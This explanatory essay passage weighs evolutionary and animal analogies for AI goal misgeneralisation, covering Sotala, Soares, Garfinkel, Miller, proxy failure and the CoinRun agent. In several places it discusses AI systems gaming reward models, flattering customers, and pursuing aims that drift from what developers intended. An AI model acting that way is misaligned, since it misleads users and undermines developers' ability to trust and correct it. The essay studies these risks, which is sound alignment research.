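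### Whether fitness was ever the target

The researcher Kaj Sotala objects that selection never aimed people at fitness, because fitness only measures how strongly selection favours something. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 36 pale, 48 intermediate and 16 dark ones. A single gene with a pale and a dark version determines their colour. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each parent passes on 100 copies of the gene. The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly that selection favoured each version.

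The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread when soot blackened English cities, and pale ones returned when the pollution declined. In Sotala's view, selection similarly gave people a mixture of desires, including for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and people still act on these. People have also long limited the size of their families. Bugos and McCarthy reported that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers do, because a small child is a burden when they move, while farmers can expect the child to work on the farm later. People who now weigh children against other things may be doing what their ancestors did.

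Sotala concludes that training an AI system to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about their children, which worked rather well, than like selecting them to care about fitness. If so, the human case is weak evidence that good values can survive a large increase in ability.

Much of this can be true without removing the worry, because the argument depends only on old drives persisting while their results change. Sotala accepts that this can happen, but he rejects the inference that an AI system's behaviour would drift so far from the intention as to become unrecognisable. Abstract drives do seem able to produce very new behaviour. Fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they did not lead people to eradicate smallpox until the twentieth century. As Sotala points out, earlier generations would probably have welcomed that result, so a big change in behaviour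 can still be a good one.

A different weakness of Sotala's comparison is that developers can't directly reward an AI for caring about human values. They reward behaviour that a rater or reward model scores highly, which can also strengthen dispositions other than caring. Selection for parental care was more reliable, because a parent who only appeared to care would probably have raised fewer surviving children.

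Other critics judge success by the species rather than the individual. More than eight billion people are alive, so human intelligence has spread human genes extremely well, even though hardly anyone was trying to. On this view, evolution produced a powerful new kind of planner that still does well at what it was selected for.

Humans have so far done well by many different standards of evolutionary success. One is the number of DNA molecules that carry human genes, and another is the number of copies of the same information in any medium. If people someday replaced their bodies with computer simulations, they would fail completely by the first standard but might do very well by the second. Past success can't settle which standard to use, and the worry about AI is about new situations like this one, where the standards give different results.

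Low birth rates are another reason for doubt. If women have 1.5 children on average and a population needs 2.1 to replace itself, each generation is 71% as large as the one before, and about 3% remain after ten generations, or around 300 years. The trend could easily reverse before then, partly because selection favours people who want more children.

Soares responds to such objections by separating two claims. The modest one is that people do not try to maximise their fitness. He asks whether you would agree to die now if something then used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would welcome this offer, but most people find it abhorrent. He also thinks parents would still love children whose DNA was somehow replaced with silicon.

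His stronger claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only the way people value fitness. People's love for their children usually serves their genes, but it could stop doing so as people gain more options, and Soares expects the same of an AI system whose aims are merely close to human ones. The thought experiments convincingly support the modest claim. The stronger claim depends on how far the system would push its other aims and what it would sacrifice for them, which is a question about *v* and *D* that we can't answer from the example of human parents.

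### What indifference to fitness adds

The researcher Ben Garfinkel agrees that training leaves an AI system's goals partly open, but he doubts that human indifference to fitness gives any additional reason for concern. He suggests that it would be more worrying if people cared only about fitness. Such people would presumably lie, steal and kill whenever it helped to spread their genes.

A calculation with invented numbers supports his doubt. No early animal could represent fitness, so indifference to it was likely from the start, whether or not capable AI tends to acquire dangerous goals. Suppose the probability of this indifference was 95% if capable AI does tend to acquire such goals and 90% if it doesn't. Observing the indifference then multiplies the odds of danger by 95/90, or about 1.06, so someone who started at 50% should move to about 51%. The update could be large only if human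 indifference to fitness would have been surprising in a world where AI is safe, and it is hard to see why it would be.

Garfinkel thinks it is more useful to examine how particular human dispositions carry over to new situations. Most people are strongly averse to killing, perhaps because our ancestors killed or cast out people who were violent at random. Yet violence was sometimes advantageous, and high estimates put the rate at one killing for every four of our ancestors. The aversion mostly persists in modern life, but a strong enough incentive can overcome it, a small minority of people barely have it, and it seems weaker when the method is unlike anything our ancestors knew, such as a drone strike. Garfinkel considers this moderately reassuring about AI systems that developers reward for not killing, and gives it a B−.

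Even that may overstate the evidence, unless AI systems will face situations like those early humans faced. Language models would be better subjects for this kind of study, because researchers know far more about a model's training data than about the lives of early humans. They can also retrain a model in environments they choose and see which dispositions carry over.

### Brains that mostly serve their genes

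Foxes that abandon dead gulls and beetles that court beer bottles attract attention because they are unusual. Most animals eat food, flee from predators and mate with their own species. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller therefore sees the animal kingdom as evidence that alignment can work. He compares genes to people and brains to superintelligent AI. Genes perceive nothing and change slowly, yet the brains that grow from them mostly behave in ways that spread those genes.

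Miller illustrates how this might happen with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. The simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each had one network that chose actions and another that judged situations as good or bad. The action network learned from these judgments, since the simulated world gave no rewards. Genes fixed the judging network for life. In the first generations most judgments were very poor, so the creatures learned foolish behaviour, such as running towards predators. Selection improved the judgments over many generations, and learning then quickly made the creatures good at surviving.

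Miller thinks that real animals succeed partly because they have many specific drives instead of one general aim. An animal can't learn from fitness itself because the results come too late, as in Byrnes's theory of the brain. A single measure would also be easier for rivals to exploit, and easier for the animal to satisfy in ways that don't help it.

He doesn't conclude that AI will be easy to align. Quadrillions of animals failed, many because they pursued the wrong things, and the animals alive today descend from the ones that succeeded. Developers can't tolerate so many failures. The number of failures is weak evidence of difficulty, though, because natural selection solves both easy and hard problems by trial and error. Vast numbers of animals died while wings evolved, but engineers didn't have to repeat that process to build an aeroplane.

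Most of the successes Miller cites occur in environments much like those in which the animals evolved, which is a bigger problem for the optimistic half of his argument. The CoinRun agent also did well on levels like the ones it trained on.

### A general account of proxy failure

John and colleagues argue that animals, brains and institutions share a problem they call proxy failure. In their terms, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. For example, a peahen regulates peacocks, and a manager regulates employees. Within the brain, a system that sets priorities regulates competing patterns of neural activity, and dopamine is a rough signal of their value. Many addictive drugs raise that signal without providing the value.

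John and colleagues expect pressure towards failure under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to raise it that do nothing for the goal. Lincoln Electric once planned to pay its typists for each keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hour tapping the same key. Newborn marsupials can face a similar incentive, because they have to crawl to a teat and there may not be enough for all. In 1920, a biologist reported seeing 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that mothers in effect use speed as a test of health, and that the young have evolved exceptionally strong forearms in response.

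After other researchers commented on the paper, John and colleagues distinguished closed proxy failure, in which optimisation itself makes the proxy worse, from open proxy failure, in which the proxy is poor for some outside reason. The distinction is useful for AI because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. When developers train a language model hard against a reward model, the failure is closed, like that of foster parents that respond too strongly to a cuckoo chick. The failures of the beetles attracted to beer bottles and of the CoinRun agent are open, because nobody designed the bottles to attract beetles or the end of the level to mislead the agent. Optimising less would help the language model, but it would not have helped the CoinRun agent, which needed different levels to train on.

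Proxies can remain useful when the regulators who use them to choose or reward others are also under selection. A peahen that prefers absurdly long tails may have sons that die young, and a company that pays its staff for the wrong thing may go bankrupt. Competition puts some of the same pressure on AI companies, but only over things customers notice and care about. If customers like flattery, competition could make AI models flatter them more.

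*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), one of the commentaries on the paper, describes another protection. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking, mating and other needs. Each drive is an imperfect proxy for fitness, but the drives approximate it better in balance than when the animal pursues one to excess. The commentary compares the striatum, a brain region that helps to choose between actions, to a parliament, and suggests that in addiction the system has become stuck on a single goal.

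Suppose an animal spends a share *x* of its time feeding and the rest watching for predators. Because it needs to do both, its prospects are proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). An equal split gives the best result, 0.25. A 70 to 30 split still gives 0.21, while feeding all the time gives 0. Two crude drives that keep interrupting each other can therefore do nearly as well as a perfect plan, even though neither is aimed at the animal's overall prospects.

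Competing drives can't correct one another if none of them responds to a particular danger. Having several objectives doesn't guarantee balance either. GPT-4o mini, for example, had two quantities to manage, and its additions to one of them grew out of control.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also recommend a variety of AI systems with different objectives, and warn against concentrating intelligence in one place. The evidence from brains supports balance within a single agent much better than balance between agents. Separate AI systems could keep one another in check only if their faults differed, which rules out copies of one model.

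### Three uses of an analogy

People may compare animals with AI to show that a drive can outlive its purpose, to estimate how often this happens, or to explain it by a mechanism that both share. The animal evidence is not equally good for all three.

One sound case is enough to show that something can happen, so squirrels, geese and gull chicks are enough to show that selecting for results can produce drives with no goal behind them. Humans support the further claim that a capable planner can understand what shaped it and still want other things. CoinRun can't establish that, because its agent may have been too simple to understand what the coin was for. The human case therefore counts against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would adopt its makers' aims as soon as it understood them. It doesn't show that an AI system would reject those aims, since developers can train a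 model to act on their aims, and nobody trained humans to value fitness for its own sake.

The animal cases are nearly useless for estimating how often drives go wrong. Biologists wrote about many of them because they were striking, and nobody has counted all the behaviours that kept working when an animal's surroundings changed. Humans are a single case of a capable mind. Suppose every process that can produce a capable mind has the same unknown chance of producing one that is indifferent to what the process favoured, and every value of this chance is equally likely at the outset. After observing one such mind, the best estimate of the chance is two-thirds, but the 95% range runs from 16% to 99%. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats evolution and AI training as two samples from the same pool.

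The comparison is most useful for explaining failures, because animals and trained agents can both acquire a disposition that nothing penalised while it was forming. This explanation predicts that moving the coin in a few training levels would reduce the failure in CoinRun, and it did. The evidence that confirms the explanation for AI comes from experiments on AI, but researchers can borrow ideas for those experiments from work on animals, such as exaggerating a cue or removing an object halfway through a task.

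The mechanism that animals and trained AI agents share explains how a system comes to pursue the wrong thing, but not whether it would also plan well, want that thing without limit, and care too little about people to restrain itself. Researchers have to test AI systems directly for those properties. To test whether an agent's desire has a limit, for example, they could give it far more of something than its task requires, add a small penalty for collecting more, and see whether it stops.
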